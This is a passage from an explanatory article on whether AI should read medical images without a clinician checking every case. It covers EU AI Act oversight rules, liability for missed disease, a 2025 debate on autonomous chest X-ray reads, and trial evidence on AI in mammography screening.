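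Article 14 seems closer to Vara's interpretation. It requires that people be able to intervene, but it requires them to confirm individual results only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Guidelines or courts could still interpret it more strictly for medicine.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI report for one patient, from oversight of the system, such as watching for falling accuracy across thousands of patients. This dispute tends to mix up the two. Autonomous reading gives up real-time oversight for some cases and relies entirely on system oversight for them. Hospitals may not be ready for that, since Beger and colleagues say that most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to keep monitoring their AI properly.

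Keeping a clinician on every case does not guarantee real-time oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and say it depends partly on available time. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

An overloaded radiologist can easily end up in that position. In the earlier example, the radiologist has 288 minutes a day for reading and needs four minutes to check each case responsibly, which is enough time for 72 cases. If the hospital sends 100, the radiologist can sign all of them only by spending less than three minutes on each. A competent person would have approved every result, but the hospital would probably not have provided the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. The Act sets no minimum time per case or maximum number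 of cases, so a regulator would have to argue this using evidence about that hospital's workload.

American regulators have taken a smaller step with chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers First Read, an Aidoc program that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but not permission to sell the product. Someone must also still finalise each preliminary report. In 2018, however, the FDA did authorise an autonomous diagnostic program, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist's review.

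### Who is liable for a missed disease

A radiologist who signs an AI report takes responsibility for it. In Beger and colleagues' version of 2035, this includes legal accountability for every AI-processed report issued under the radiologist's name. They ask what should happen when the AI makes an error the radiologist could not reasonably have caught, and say that different countries are still developing liability rules for AI reports. In Agten's bleaker version, a large remote workforce audits AI output at high volume for little more than a trainee's pay.

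If no radiologist signs the report, a patient's claim would presumably be against the hospital, the manufacturer or both. The hospital chose the software and its place in the workflow, and might have ignored a monitoring alert. The manufacturer may have to pay if the software was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, does not require an injured person to prove negligence, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But a missed cancer does not prove a defect, because every screening test misses some. A patient would probably have to show that the software performed worse than people were entitled to expect.

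Autonomous reading might therefore be fairer to clinicians than having them sign off on AI readings they had no time to check. It could be worse for patients if the hospital and the manufacturer blame each other for failures, so their contract should specify who pays for each kind.

### Should a clinician see every case?

*Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, by Carey, describes a December 2025 debate in which the chest radiologist Saurabh Jha argued that keeping a human in the loop does not mean involving one in every X-ray. Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine reports without a pathologist checking the number. For portable X-rays, which are common in intensive care, he would have AI answer only three questions: whether tubes and lines are in the right place, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed.

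The comparison with a blood count is only partly convincing, because a blood analyser measures something specific, while a chest X-ray can show a tumour nobody was looking for. The comparison works better for repeated X-rays of an intensive care patient, where doctors usually have a narrow question and examine the patient anyway. But audience members pointed out that even there, AI would have to recognise a huge variety of tubes and devices.

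Warren Gefter, a retired chest radiologist, argued against autonomy, citing AI reports that described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray or compared the image with earlier scans that did not exist. Amy Hong, who judged the debate, cited a study in which up to 20% of AI-generated reports contained unsupported statements. Gefter also said that autonomous AI would need reliable real-time detection of falling performance, which did not exist. Nine months later, Vara got its certificate for mammograms based on a system meant to do this, though no published trial has tested how quickly the system detects a problem.

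The two debaters disagreed less than their roles suggest. Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying normal chest X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce, and suggested letting AI read the cases it can classify with certainty. Most of his objections apply to AI that writes complete reports. Software that can only return "normal" or pass the case on can't report an artificial hip that isn't there, although it can still miss a tumour.

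Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol want to separate the roles of AI and radiologists, partly because radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. RSNA describes three arrangements they propose. In the first, AI prepares a case before the radiologist interprets it. In the second, the radiologist goes first and leaves the report to AI. In the third, the hospital divides the cases so that AI completes some, radiologists complete others, and both work on the rest.

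Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal addresses a real weakness of co-reading, since radiologists can't defer too much to an AI result they aren't shown. But the third arrangement only moves the problem to the rule that divides cases between AI and radiologists. They want pilot programmes that measure patient outcomes as well as efficiency, and a clinical certification process separate from the FDA's safety review.

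The strongest trial evidence supports having a clinician read every case, at least for mammograms. In MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the programme still needed only 1.15 readings per woman, with no increase in interval cancers. The PRAIM scenario would lower this to about 0.87, but that further reduction is fairly small, and no randomised trial with follow-up for interval cancers supports it yet. Many women also prefer at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram, according to surveys mentioned in Applied Radiology. A programme with enough radiologists to read each mammogram carefully once would be sensible to keep doing so for now.

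If radiologists are so short of time that they would otherwise leave X-rays for weeks or approve them at a glance, leaving the clearest cases to AI could be safer. For this to hold, the hospital would have to use some of the time saved on the remaining cases and on a large enough audit.

In intensive care, AI already handles most assessments without a human check. In the hypothetical 24-bed unit described earlier, the warning program made 288 assessments in a shift and produced about 19 alerts. Nobody reviewed the other 269, which included about one deteriorating patient. A nurse at the bedside may still notice that patient getting worse, but a woman whose mammogram is read only by AI has usually left the clinic and may not return for two years.
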